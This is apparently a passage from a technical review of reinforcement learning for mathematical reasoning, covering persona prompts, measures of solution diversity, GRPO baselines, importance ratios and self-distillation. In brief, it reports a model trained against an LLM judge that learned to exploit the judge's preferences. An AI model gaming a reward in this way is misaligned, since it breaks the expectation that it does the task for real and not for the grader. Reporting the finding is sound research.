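Embedding distance is a poor guide to whether two mathematical solutions use different methods. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 17 annotators judge 80 pairs of correct solutions by whether both solutions took the same approach. The study then compared these judgments with embedding distance and a measure of overlapping word sequences. Both measures sometimes placed solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

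They found two causes. The first is that correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their method, because they restate the conditions, begin with the same steps and present the answer in the same way. The median overlap in vocabulary was 61%, which leaves little text that could reflect the method. The second is that small changes of notation, such as turning y = mx + b into mx − y + b = 0, were enough to push the embeddings of solutions with the same approach further apart than those of solutions with different approaches. Personas are likely to cause this kind of rewriting. An auditor and a poet would phrase the same proof differently, which would move its embeddings apart.

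Responses can also vary within a task while staying much the same from one task to the next. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse and found it in models that they trained by reinforcement learning to act over several turns. Dilkes and colleagues use the term more loosely, for text that varies on the surface but has the same meaning. The *RAGEN-2* analysis splits the total variety of a model's reasoning Z, across all tasks X, into two parts:

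H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) is the variety of the reasoning Z within a task X, which researchers usually track as entropy. I(X; Z) is how much information the reasoning carries about which task it came from. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls towards zero.

To estimate I(X; Z), the researchers calculate how probable each piece of reasoning would be under every task in the batch, then check whether it is most probable under the task that produced it. With 64 tasks, reasoning unrelated to the task would pass this check 1.6% of the time. Their estimates of I(X; Z) correlated with final performance at up to 0.39, while the correlations for entropy were slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.14. They trace the collapse to groups in which the rewards barely differ, which makes the reward-driven part of the update weak, so the parts that act on every task alike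 dominate.

The same check would suit personas. Suppose a skeptic persona begins every solution by doubting the obvious method and an auditor persona ends every solution with the same checklist. The rollouts for each task would become more varied, but the added variety would be unrelated to the task. These habits would also increase the mutual information between persona and response, which *UpSkill* maximizes, because they make each persona easy to recognize.

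### Approach

Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in viewpoint (such as using coordinates instead of classical geometry). Two annotators labeled each of 80 pairs of solutions and agreed on 64. GPT-5.2, as a judge, matched the final human labels on 85% of the pairs and disagreed on only two of the 64 pairs on which the annotators had agreed.

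The researchers then had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions to 469 problems, each with at least three known approaches. Measures that take less compute, including embedding distance and a count of distinct equations, usually distinguished solution sets with one approach from those with two. They were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

The next table gives the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions to a problem, before and after reinforcement learning.

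| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| With a reward for distance between embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| With a reward for different wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| With a reward for different equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

At 7 billion parameters, models trained with any of the three variety rewards used fewer approaches than the model trained with GRPO alone, though their answers still varied in the ways that earned the reward. Lee and colleagues also tried using the judge's assessment as the reward. The model learned to exploit the judge's preferences and did not broaden its approaches, so a judge that works well as a test may still fail as a reward.

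### Valid and invalid variety

Measures of variety in wording and meaning can also rise because the model makes more kinds of mistakes. For example, the gibberish personas that Moon and colleagues tested produced widely spread but often invalid answers. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Diversity* that this is a general danger of encouraging variety in mathematics, where there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. In one method they compared, the entropy of the model's next-token choices rose sharply late in training, which researchers would normally take as a sign of more exploration, but accuracy leveled off or fell.

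They propose a measure that counts only correct responses, called effective entropy:

H_eff = −Σ r(y) π(y | x) log π(y | x)

Here r(y) is 1 if response y is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Ordinary entropy has the same formula without r(y).

Effective entropy still depends on accuracy as well as variety, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model can produce four correct responses to a task, all equally likely. If their total probability is 20%, the effective entropy is 0.60. If the total rises to 40% and the four stay equally likely, the effective entropy rises to 0.92, even though the correct responses are no more varied.

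For a cleaner comparison, Fu and colleagues matched the number of correct solutions. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and another with GRPO plus a reward for effective entropy, then took 32 attempts from each at every problem in a mathematics benchmark. Both models solved 441 of the problems correctly at least eight times. For each of these problems, the researchers drew exactly eight correct solutions per model, removed the final answers and grouped the solutions by method. The GRPO model averaged 2.31 methods per problem, and the model with the entropy reward averaged 2.68. The findings of Lee and colleagues are a reason for some caution, because the grouping relied on embeddings. But Fu and colleagues had set the distance threshold using pairs that two annotators had labeled by method, and the grouping was right on most new pairs.

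Neither model used personas, but any persona test needs the same matching. If personas raised the number of correct solutions in 32 attempts from four to eight, the larger set would probably contain more methods even if the personas didn't affect how the model chose between methods. A check of both models' correct solutions also found that about 7% reached the right answer with a flaw in the logic.

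### Which tasks get solved

*PoTRE* (2026) describes a system that runs several reasoning procedures side by side. It measures how well two procedures complement each other by the probability that one solves a task the other has failed, and it presents the results as proof that the procedures reason in fundamentally different ways. The probability alone can't establish that, because a second attempt under the same prompt would also solve some of the tasks the first one missed. If a model solves every task in a set 30% of the time, a second plain attempt will solve about 30% of the tasks the first one missed. A persona adds variety only if it solves more of those tasks than a repeat of the plain prompt does.

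### When splitting attempts helps

Suppose that two approaches to a task succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and that the model has k attempts. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, compare two ways to use them. If half of the attempts take each approach, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)^(k/2) (1 − p₂)^(k/2)

If the model instead picks an approach at random for each attempt, every attempt succeeds with the mixture's probability p, and the result is

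1 − (1 − p)^k

When the model picks each approach at random half the time, p is the average of p₁ and p₂, and splitting the attempts evenly is never worse than this random mixture. Under the split, a pair of attempts, one with each approach, fails both times with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Under the mixture, that probability is (1 − p)², where 1 − p is the average of 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. The product of two numbers never exceeds the square of their average, and equals it only when the numbers are the same. Splitting attempts between two personas that succeed equally often on a task therefore gains nothing over mixing them at random.

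The table works this out for p₁ = 0.30, p₂ = 0.02 and k = 8.

| How the model chooses its approach | Success rate per attempt | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Better approach 5% of the time | 0.034 | 0.24 |
| Each approach half the time, at random | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Four attempts with each approach | 0.16 on average | 0.78 |
| Better approach every time | 0.30 | 0.94 |

Most of the gain comes from trying a neglected approach more often. Raising the better approach from 5% of attempts to half of them increases the probability of at least one success from 0.24 to 0.75, while assigning exactly four attempts to each approach adds less than 0.03. In this example, an even split would lower the probability for a model that already takes the better approach more than about 54% of the time.

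The better approach varies from task to task, and a model that looks balanced on average may strongly favor one approach on each task. Suppose the model takes the better approach 5% of the time on half of the tasks and 95% of the time on the other half. Its average probability of success is then 0.59, well below the 0.78 from an even split on every task. Wu and colleagues found such an imbalance in models they had trained on two search methods.

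All of this assumes that the prompt changes the model's approach. Wu and colleagues doubt that instructions can do this reliably, because models often fail to follow instructions to use a strategy they rarely choose. They instead train the model to respond to a label for each approach. Personas are probably less reliable than strategy instructions, since most don't name an approach.

### Attempts that fail together

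Shah and colleagues offer another way to think about repetitive attempts. They estimate how many independent attempts a set of k similar ones is worth:

k_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the successes of any two attempts. At ρ = 0.5, 16 attempts count as 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9. Adding more attempts hardly helps, because k_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

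Shah and colleagues call the formula a crude heuristic. It comes from the statistics of totals and averages. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that correlation between votes multiplies the variance of the vote count by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The chance of at least one success doesn't follow the same rule. Suppose each of 16 attempts succeeds 30% of the time. Half the time, all 16 share a single outcome, and the other half they are independent. The correlation is 0.5, so the formula gives 1.9 independent attempts and a 49% chance of at least one success, but the true chance is 65%.

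Two personas may have a high ρ and still be quite different if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Separately sampled attempts at one task with one fixed prompt are independent, but pooling tasks produces a correlation because most attempts succeed on the easy ones and fail on the hard ones. As with *PoTRE*'s measure, the fair comparison is with two attempts without personas at the same tasks.

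Personas can have highly correlated errors in practice. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes three personas that debated whether evidence supported claims. The correlation between their errors was 0.86 for the advocate and the domain expert, 0.65 for the skeptic and the domain expert, and 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate. The average of these correlations gives a k_eff of about 1.3 for the three personas. On two harder datasets, the correlation between the skeptic and the advocate was lower, at 0.29 and 0.38. Because the personas spoke in turn, some of the agreement may come from seeing one another's arguments, which would not happen in separate rollouts.

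### The test to run before training

The most useful test is the coverage comparison that Dilkes and colleagues ran on their untrained models, with and without the strategy instructions. Unlike counting approaches, it doesn't require judging what makes two solutions different. The table adds their results for fewer attempts and the share of responses cut off at the 4,096-token limit.

| Model and prompt | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | Cut off |
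|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, plain | 0.080 | 0.256 | 0.512 | 8.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with instructions | 0.077 | 0.254 | 0.544 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, plain | 0.144 | 0.367 | 0.633 | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, with instructions | 0.141 | 0.361 | 0.558 | 19.6% |

The smaller model, whose coverage rose, was also the one that later gained from training with the instructions. But at 16 attempts the instructions made almost no difference to either model, and the training groups had only eight rollouts. The coverage that the instructions added at 1.7 billion parameters came from problems that the model solves very rarely, so few groups would contain such a success. These successes could still add up over a long training run, but it isn't clear that they explain the smaller model's gain.

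The rise at 1.7 billion parameters, about four problems, could also be luck. Suppose the model solved eight problems only with the instructions and four only with the plain prompt. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 39% of the time.

The length limit makes the 4-billion-parameter result harder to interpret. More than a fifth of the model's plain responses exceeded it. Ordinary training reduced this to 1.2%, but coverage stayed about the same, at 0.642. Dilkes and colleagues conclude that the limit held this model back more than a lack of approaches did, so the instructions had nothing to add. That could explain why the instructions didn't help, but not why they hurt, since slightly fewer responses ran over the limit with them than without. The averages could still hide a difference on the hardest problems, where solutions tend to be longest.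 Testing with a longer limit would help settle this, but Dilkes and colleagues tried the larger model only with the shorter one.

Alternatively, the instructions may have distracted the model on problems it could barely solve. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time with the plain prompt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the instructions cut that rate to 0.3%, the chance falls to 54%. Changes this small on a few hard problems would hardly affect pass@1, which fits the table.

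### Does the content of the persona matter?

Even if coverage really rises, the content of the personas may not be the cause, because unrelated text can also make a model's responses more varied. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) reports more distinct answers when a random word or sentence comes before the request. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports that adding random vectors, which correspond to no words, to the model's input raised pass@k when combined with ordinary temperature sampling. The proposed explanation is that the strange input makes the first few tokens less predictable, so responses start in different directions, and that its influence then fades.

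Other work also suggests that the beginning of a response is important. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), varying only the first token of the reasoning improved pass@k more than raising the temperature did, particularly for k between 8 and 32, and mostly preserved single-attempt accuracy. Those models had at most about a billion parameters. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), a model trained by completing solutions that a smaller model had begun. Most of the beginnings gave no real guidance or were misleading, yet the training still improved performance.

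Content also appears to matter. Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, gave an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model either descriptions of strategies or bare numbers as labels. The strategies clearly improved pass@k when k was small or moderate, and the numbers rarely did as well. The advantage shrank as k grew, which suggests that the strategies mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

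Dilkes and colleagues found the opposite pattern at 1.7 billion parameters, where the instructions made a difference only at 256 attempts. The position of the text in the prompt may explain this. Xu and colleagues found that strategies worked better before the problem than after it, and Dilkes and colleagues put their instructions after it. But the two studies also used different models, strategies and benchmarks, so this is only a guess.

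Sometimes ordinary sampling provides enough variety. In *MARS* (2025), several copies of a model review an answer before another copy makes the final decision. Giving the reviewers roles, such as conservative or aggressive, barely improved the results. The reviews already varied by chance, and the aggressive reviewers often criticized correct answers.

### A short test protocol

These results suggest a test that researchers could run before training with any set of personas:

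1. Choose a few hundred tasks that the plain prompt solves only rarely, and discard the attempts used to choose them. If those attempts stay in the comparison, the plain prompt starts with a set of known failures, and almost any new set of attempts will seem better.
2. Sample the untrained model with the personas, with the plain prompt, with the plain prompt a second time, and with meaningless personas. Use the same number of attempts per task, the same temperature and the same length limit throughout. The meaningless personas can be gibberish versions of the real ones, like those of Moon and colleagues. If the real personas produce longer responses, give the plain prompt extra attempts until the total number of tokens is equal.
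3. Compare coverage at the size of a training group, such as eight, and at a large k. List the tasks gained and lost, and count separately the responses that hit the length limit or that the checker can't read.
4. Where there are enough correct solutions, draw the same number from each set of attempts and count the approaches. Hide the persona from the judge, and have people check a sample of its decisions.
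5. Train with the personas only if they solve clearly more tasks than both plain runs and the meaningless personas, by a margin larger than the difference between the two plain runs. If the meaningless personas do equally well, the descriptions are adding nothing, and random text would be a simpler way to get the same variety.

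## Assigning personas to rollouts and computing the update

Before training with a set of personas, researchers have to decide which rollouts get which persona and whether the persona stays in the prompt when they compute the update. Both choices affect what the model learns from the same responses.

### Mixed groups and shared conditions

In a mixed group, rollouts for the same task use different conditions. Dilkes and colleagues build every group of eight from one rollout under each of their five strategy instructions and three under the plain prompt. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) assigns conditions at random. GPT-4o mini suggests two mathematical ideas for each problem, such as generating functions, and each of the eight rollouts has a 50% chance of getting one of them and otherwise gets none. A given idea is therefore missing from about 10% of groups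 and appears only once in another 27%.

In a shared-condition group, all the rollouts have the same condition, which changes from one task to the next. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) draws a written persona at random for each task, puts it in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the task), and then applies ordinary GRPO. *UpSkill* (Shah and colleagues) assigns its numbered codes in the same way.

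GRPO compares each rollout only with the others in its group, so personas add variety to that comparison only when a group mixes them. If every rollout in a group has the same persona, GRPO never compares a correct answer given as an auditor with a wrong one given as a skeptic. *UpSkill* accounts for the other codes through the reward, part of which is larger when a response is more probable under its own code than on average across all codes.

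The share of plain rollouts may matter too. Lee and colleagues found that average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.7% when every rollout was given an idea, 59.8% when half were plain, and 56.6% when three quarters were plain. Ordinary GRPO scored 55.7%. The paper lists a single random seed, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

### How often a group contains a success

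The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose the plain prompt solves a task 5% of the time, and compare three groups of eight.

| Group | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Eight plain rollouts | 0.337 |
| Three plain, one condition that succeeds 30% of the time, four that succeed 2% of the time | 0.446 |
| Three plain, five conditions that succeed 2% of the time | 0.225 |

The middle figure is 1 − 0.95³ × 0.70 × 0.98⁴. One good condition more than offsets four bad ones, but if all five are bad, the group is a third less likely than a plain group to contain a success. If four conditions succeed 2% of the time, the fifth has to succeed about 16% of the time for the mixed group to match the plain one.

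Groups in which every rollout shares one condition are less likely to contain a success here than mixed groups. Suppose that, of every eight groups, three are plain, one uses the 30% condition, and four use a 2% condition. On average, 31.9% of these groups contain a success, compared with 44.6% of mixed groups. Sharing puts all the attempts under the 30% condition into a few groups, where one or two attempts would usually have been enough. With the same proportions of conditions, a mixed group is always at least as likely to contain a success as the average shared-condition group.

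### Two baselines for the same rewards

A drawback of mixing personas in a group is that some of the differences in reward come from the personas and not from how well each rollout used its prompt. Suppose half of the rollouts for a task have an expert persona, which succeeds 80% of the time, and half have a child persona, which succeeds 20% of the time. Overall accuracy is 50%, so the variance of the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within each persona it is only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The remaining 0.3² = 0.09 comes from the difference between the personas, whose average rewards are each 0.3 from the overall mean.

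GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group (a pooled baseline) from each rollout's reward. The alternative is to subtract the mean reward of that rollout's persona. The table shows these differences before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Rollout | Share of rollouts | Pooled baseline | Separate baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, correct | 40% | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Expert, wrong | 10% | −0.5 | −0.8 |
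| Child, correct | 10% | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Child, wrong | 40% | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The pooled baseline gives expert rollouts an average advantage of +0.3 and child rollouts an average of −0.3, while separate baselines make both averages zero. The effect of the pooled baseline's offset depends on whether the persona is still in the prompt when the training algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters.

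### If the persona stays in the prompt

For each rollout, the algorithm multiplies the advantage by ∇ log π(y | x, c), the gradient of the log-probability of response y given task x and persona c. The probabilities of all possible responses to one prompt add up to 1. Changing the parameters can't change that total, so its gradient is zero:

Σ ∇π(y | x, c) = 0

Because ∇π = π ∇ log π, this is the same as

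E[∇ log π(y | x, c)] = 0

where the average is over responses sampled with that same prompt. Adding 0.3 to the advantage of every expert rollout therefore adds 0.3 × 0 to the expected update. The child persona's −0.3 disappears in the same way. With either baseline, the expected update raises the success rate under each persona.

The offset remains within a single group. With four rollouts per persona, all four expert rollouts succeed and all four child rollouts fail in 17% of groups. In those groups, the pooled baseline reinforces every expert response and discourages every child response, although no rollout did better than another with the same prompt. These effects cancel out only over many groups, so a pooled baseline mainly adds noise as long as the persona stays in the prompt.

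Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Stratified GRPO* that computing advantages over the pooled group, rather than within each subgroup, raises their variance by exactly the variance between subgroups, which is 0.09 in this illustration. The theorem is about the advantages, so computing them separately may not reduce gradient noise by the same proportion.

GRPO departs from this derivation in three ways:

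- The group mean includes the rollout's own reward. In a group of eight, this shrinks the expected update to 7/8 of its size but leaves its direction unchanged.
- GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The difference between the personas raises this from 0.4 to 0.5 in the illustration, so differences within a persona count for a fifth less. The standard deviation also varies with the rewards in each group, so the offset cancels only approximately.
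- GRPO clips the update. It stops reinforcing a token in a good response once the token's probability has risen by a set amount since sampling, often 20%, and stops discouraging a token in a bad response after a similar fall. Removing some pushes but not others also makes the cancellation approximate. The effect is small at first, because no probability has changed yet when the update begins.

### A separate baseline for each persona

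Separate baselines need several rollouts per persona. If a persona has n rollouts, subtracting their mean shrinks its expected update to (n − 1)/n of its full size, which is half for two rollouts and zero for one. In Dilkes and colleagues' layout, all five rollouts with instructions would get an advantage of zero. Even four expert rollouts have a 41% chance of all getting the same reward, in which case they contribute nothing. Separate baselines therefore require fewer personas per group or larger groups.

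Zhu and colleagues also divide by each subgroup's standard deviation. This gives more weight to subgroups that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed. A persona with a 2% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.14, so improving its success rate would count almost three times as much as improving the expert's. The subgroup estimates are unreliable when subgroups are small, so the researchers blend them with the pooled estimates.

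Zhu and colleagues trained models to use a search engine, without personas. They grouped rollouts by how many searches the model had made and gave each group its own baseline. Their method scored up to 11.3 points higher than GRPO on question answering. Because the model chose how many searches to make, the differences between groups held useful information about how often to search, which separate baselines discard. Zhu and colleagues argue that comparing all rollouts together discouraged repeated searches before the model had learned to use them well. When researchers assign the personas, the model has no such choice to learn, so separate baselines discard nothing it needs. The theoretical case for separate baselines is therefore stronger for assigned personas than for searches, although the experiments tested only searches.

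Lee and colleagues use a formula that can give either baseline or something in between:

A = (r − r_c) + λ(r_c − r_all)

Here r is the rollout's reward, r_c is the average reward for its condition and r_all is the average for the group. Setting λ to 0 gives each condition its own baseline, and setting it to 1 gives the pooled baseline. Plain rollouts always get the pooled baseline. The researchers tried λ values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which gave average accuracies of 55.6%, 56.7% and 59.8%. The best value, 1.1, gives slightly more weight to the difference between conditions than GRPO does.

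This is weak evidence against separate baselines. In the expert and child illustration, raising λ from 1.0 to 1.1 changes each advantage by only 0.03, which seems too little to explain a gain of 3 points. The researchers did not test values near 0. They also updated the plain prompt using responses the model had written with the ideas in its prompt, and in that setup the difference between conditions has another effect.

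### If the persona is removed

The aim is often to improve the plain policy, π(y | x). One could sample a response y with the expert persona c, delete the persona, and compute the gradient as if the model had written y under the plain prompt x. The gradient is then ∇ log π(y | x), but the responses come from π(y | x, c). Because these two policies differ, the average of this gradient is generally no longer zero.

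The average over expert responses is now the direction that makes the plain policy imitate the expert persona. (Formally, it reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the plain policy's distribution is from the expert's.) The pooled baseline's +0.3 therefore pushes the plain policy toward the expert's whole manner of writing, including its vocabulary, length and layout, while the −0.3 pushes it away from everything typical of the child persona.

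Suppose, as an illustration, that every expert response begins with a list of definitions, whether or not the answer is correct. With the pooled baseline, the average push toward this habit is

0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3

With a separate baseline, it is

0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0

What remains with a separate baseline is

p(1 − p) × (average gradient for correct responses − average gradient for wrong ones)

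where p is the persona's success rate. The plain policy learns from whatever distinguishes the expert's correct responses from its wrong ones, and the habits common to both cancel out. So separate baselines matter much more when the persona is removed than when it stays.

Imitating a persona's whole manner is sometimes appropriate. If looking for a symmetry works better than other strategies on a problem, the plain policy should probably look for symmetries more often, and it learns to do so from the difference between conditions. But a persona's manner also includes much that has nothing to do with solving the problem.

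Lee and colleagues add a small update of this kind to ordinary training with the ideas in the prompt. They multiply log π(y | x) by the advantage and do not correct for the different prompt. Average accuracy was 56.0% without the added update, 59.8% when its weight was 0.1, and 53.6% when its weight was 0.5, which is below ordinary GRPO. They suggest that too large a weight ties the policy too closely to the sampled responses. Another possible reason is that the added term has no clipping to limit how far the model can lower the probability of a failed response.

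### Importance ratios

The mismatch between the two policies has an exact correction, called an importance ratio:

w = π(y | x) / π(y | x, c)

Each response sampled with the expert persona c is weighted by w = π(y | x) / π(y | x, c), so a response that is twice as likely with the persona as without it gets a weight of 1/2. In expectation, the weighted average over these responses equals an ordinary average over responses sampled without the persona. The expected update therefore raises the policy's success rate without the persona. The weighted gradient of log π(y | x) also averages to zero, so adding a constant to every reward does not change the expected update.

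The ratio becomes unstable over long texts because it is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose each token in a typical expert response is 1% less likely under the plain prompt. Over 2,000 tokens, the ratio is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two billionths. Yet the average ratio over all possible expert responses is exactly 1, so a few rare responses must have enormous ratios. Most updates would be close to zero, and an occasional one would be far too large.

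Implementations of GRPO usually apply a separate ratio to each token. These ratios stay moderate, but each corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the model having written all the preceding text with the persona in its prompt.

If the usual clipping applies to these ratios, it also biases the plain policy toward phrases typical of the persona. Suppose a phrase typical of the expert persona is a single token with a probability of 0.5 with the persona and 0.1 without it, which gives a ratio of 0.2. When the answer is correct, the update still reinforces the phrase, with a weight of 0.2. When the answer is wrong, the update doesn't discourage the phrase, because the ratio is already below the lower clipping limit of 0.8.

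Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, changed the ratio to get around a related problem. To make a reasoning model less wordy, they used groups of four normal rollouts and four in which the model could not produce words such as "wait" and "however". In the responses that used "wait" most, the model gave it an average probability of 0.88 where it occurred. With clipping, updates stop lowering the probability of such a word once it falls to 0.70, at least until the next set of rollouts. They replaced the sampling probability in the ratio with a fixed 0.125, so that updates can keep lowering the word's probability until it reaches 0.10. The result is no longer a true importance ratio, because the model did not sample the word with a probability of 0.125. The trained model was more accurate than one trained with GRPO and wrote less, but the method also changed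 the advantages, so it isn't clear how much the new ratio helped.

Dilkes and colleagues tested importance ratios with their strategy instructions. When they used the rewards to update only the plain policy, with a ratio to correct for the instructions, 61.6% of responses hit the length limit by the end of training, compared with 2.3% in ordinary training. The figure was 9.3% when they split the weight equally between the plain policy and the policy with instructions, and 2.0% when they updated only the policy with instructions. The theory predicts this kind of trouble, but each figure comes from a single run. The first version also stopped training the policy with instructions directly, so the ratio may not be the only cause. The researchers tried adding terms that kept the two policies close together, which should keep the ratios near 1, but the early gain largely disappeared over three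 runs.

### Separating the sampling policy from the trained one: *R²PO*

Researchers can also train a separate policy just to produce rollouts. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R²PO*, argue that the best policy for sampling during training differs from the best one for answering users, because training benefits from varied attempts, including some failures. They add a small network, called a rollout head, that adjusts the model's scores for each possible next token when sampling training rollouts. The method uses no persona or instruction, and they remove the rollout head after training.

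Training alternates between two stages:

1. The main model stays fixed while the rollout head trains for 150 steps. Its reward for each rollout is 1 divided by the number of rollouts in the group with the same score, standardized within the group. If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets 1 before standardization and each of the others gets 1/7.
2. The rollout head stays fixed while the main model trains for 200 steps on the head's rollouts, with the usual rewards for correct answers and format.

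The same rule gives 1 to a single failure among seven correct answers, so on easy tasks the head learns to fail more often. This fits its purpose of avoiding groups with identical scores.

The main model learns from text that a different policy sampled, as it does when researchers remove a persona. The ratio in the paper's formula divides the main model's current probabilities by its earlier ones, so it corrects for changes in the main model since sampling but not for the effect of the head. However, all the rollouts in a group come from the same head, so the group mean is already the right baseline for that head. Habits shared by the head's correct and wrong responses therefore largely cancel out, as they do with separate persona baselines.

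After training on GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 45.6% on the harder MATH-500 benchmark with *R²PO* and 42.2% with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 54.4% to 57.2% on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K itself. Tests with the smaller model make it doubtful that the separate sampler was the main cause:

| Training method | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.74 |
| Alternating stages without a rollout head | 82.18 |
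| Rollout head with the reward for rare scores | 83.17 |
| Rollout head with the ordinary reward | 83.55 |

When Wang and colleagues left out the head but kept an alternating schedule, more than half of the gain over GRPO remained. With the head and its special reward, the model solved only about 13 more of the 1,319 test questions, and it did at least as well with the ordinary reward. The head also added 315 million parameters during training. A persona prompt adds none, but its text stays the same as the model changes, whereas the head is retrained every cycle.

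## Transferring what personas find to the model used without them

Training with a persona in the prompt improves π(y | x, c), the model's responses y to task x under persona c. Users normally send the task alone, so they depend on π(y | x), which the reward does not force to improve as well. A model could learn to look for a symmetry whenever an instruction mentions symmetry and otherwise respond as before. Its training rewards would then rise without any improvement in π(y | x).

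Researchers have tried three ways to transfer the improvement to the model used without a persona. The first relies on shared parameters, since an update made under one prompt also changes the model's behavior under others. The second deletes the added text and applies the rewards to the plain prompt, usually with importance ratios to correct for the responses having been sampled under a different prompt. The third adds self-distillation, which trains the model under the plain prompt to imitate what it wrote with the added text. Most of the evidence comes from strategy instructions, hints and format templates, not personas.

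### Relying on shared parameters

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, rely entirely on the shared parameters for the transfer. Their prompt augmentation method draws a random template for each problem and uses it for all eight rollouts. The templates mostly prescribe a layout, such as reasoning inside special tags or a separate section that checks the solution. None of them gives the model an identity or a mathematical strategy. The model receives a format reward for following the template, in addition to the reward for a correct answer. They trained two models with 13 templates and one with 35, then tested each under its default prompt.

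The table shows average percent accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a widely used variant of GRPO that, among other changes, lets an update raise a token's probability further than GRPO does.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Prompt augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 42.6 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.8 | 54.4 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.7 | 53.9 | 56.2 |

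These gains are probably somewhat inflated. For every method, Lu and colleagues report the checkpoint that did best on the test benchmarks, and prompt augmentation had more checkpoints to choose from because it kept improving past 2,000 steps, while the baselines collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500. The reported error margins come from testing the same checkpoint five times, not from repeated training. On Qwen3-1.7B, prompt augmentation's reported checkpoint merely ties with DAPO at 60.7% when every question, rather than every benchmark, counts equally.

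Without the format rewards, the model ignored most of the template instructions, wrote free-form solutions and collapsed at about 1,500 steps. Adding varied text to the prompt was therefore not enough; the model also had to follow it.

The DeepSeek model's default template was one of its 35, so fewer than 3% of its training groups used it. The large gain under that template is good evidence that improvements can pass from one prompt to another through shared parameters. To explain this, Lu and colleagues split the gradient under template k into two parts:

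G_k = G_shared + ξ_k

G_shared improves the model's performance at mathematics under any template, while ξ_k depends on the wording and format of template k. Averaging over many templates keeps the shared part and largely cancels the template-specific parts. This cancellation is desirable for templates because the plain policy doesn't need to learn a particular set of tags. For a strategy or a persona, however, the specific part includes the approach that the researchers hoped to transfer. If this account is right, shared parameters should transfer general skill better than a persona's distinctive way of working.

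### Self-distillation with strategy instructions

Distilling a prompt into a model predates RLVR. Dilkes and colleagues trace the idea to Askell and colleagues, who introduced context distillation in 2021 to make a model behave without a prompt as it did with one. Snell and colleagues extended it in 2022 to prompts containing instructions, examples and a scratch pad. Both teams used a fixed, prompted model as the teacher and no task reward.

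Dilkes and colleagues combine distillation with reinforcement learning in a method called instruction-conditioned exploration. The teacher and the student are the same model under two prompts. The teacher is π_T = π(y | x, c), with a strategy instruction c in the prompt, and the student is the plain policy, π_S = π(y | x). Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a mixed group of eight rollouts per problem, five with instructions and three without.
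2. A program checks the answers, and DAPO updates the model with each rollout's own prompt still in place. This is the reward term.
3. The method sets aside the wrong rollouts, takes the instructions off the correct ones, and makes those responses more probable under the plain prompt. This is the distillation term.

The full objective, which training maximizes, is

J = J_reward − β KL(π_T⁺ ‖ π_S)

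where π_T⁺ is the teacher's distribution restricted to correct responses and β is a weight, set to 0.1 in the main experiments. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

With the teacher as P, this is the forward KL, which is large when the plain policy gives a low probability to something the teacher often writes. Training treats the teacher as fixed in this term, so reducing the divergence means raising the average log-probability of the correct responses under the plain prompt.

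Suppose half of the teacher's correct solutions use symmetry and half use brute force, while the plain policy uses symmetry only 1% of the time. If the plain policy's share of symmetry fell to 0.01%, the forward KL would rise from 1.61 to 3.91, while the reverse KL would rise only from 0.64 to 0.69. Forward KL therefore penalizes the plain policy much more for losing an approach that it already rarely uses.

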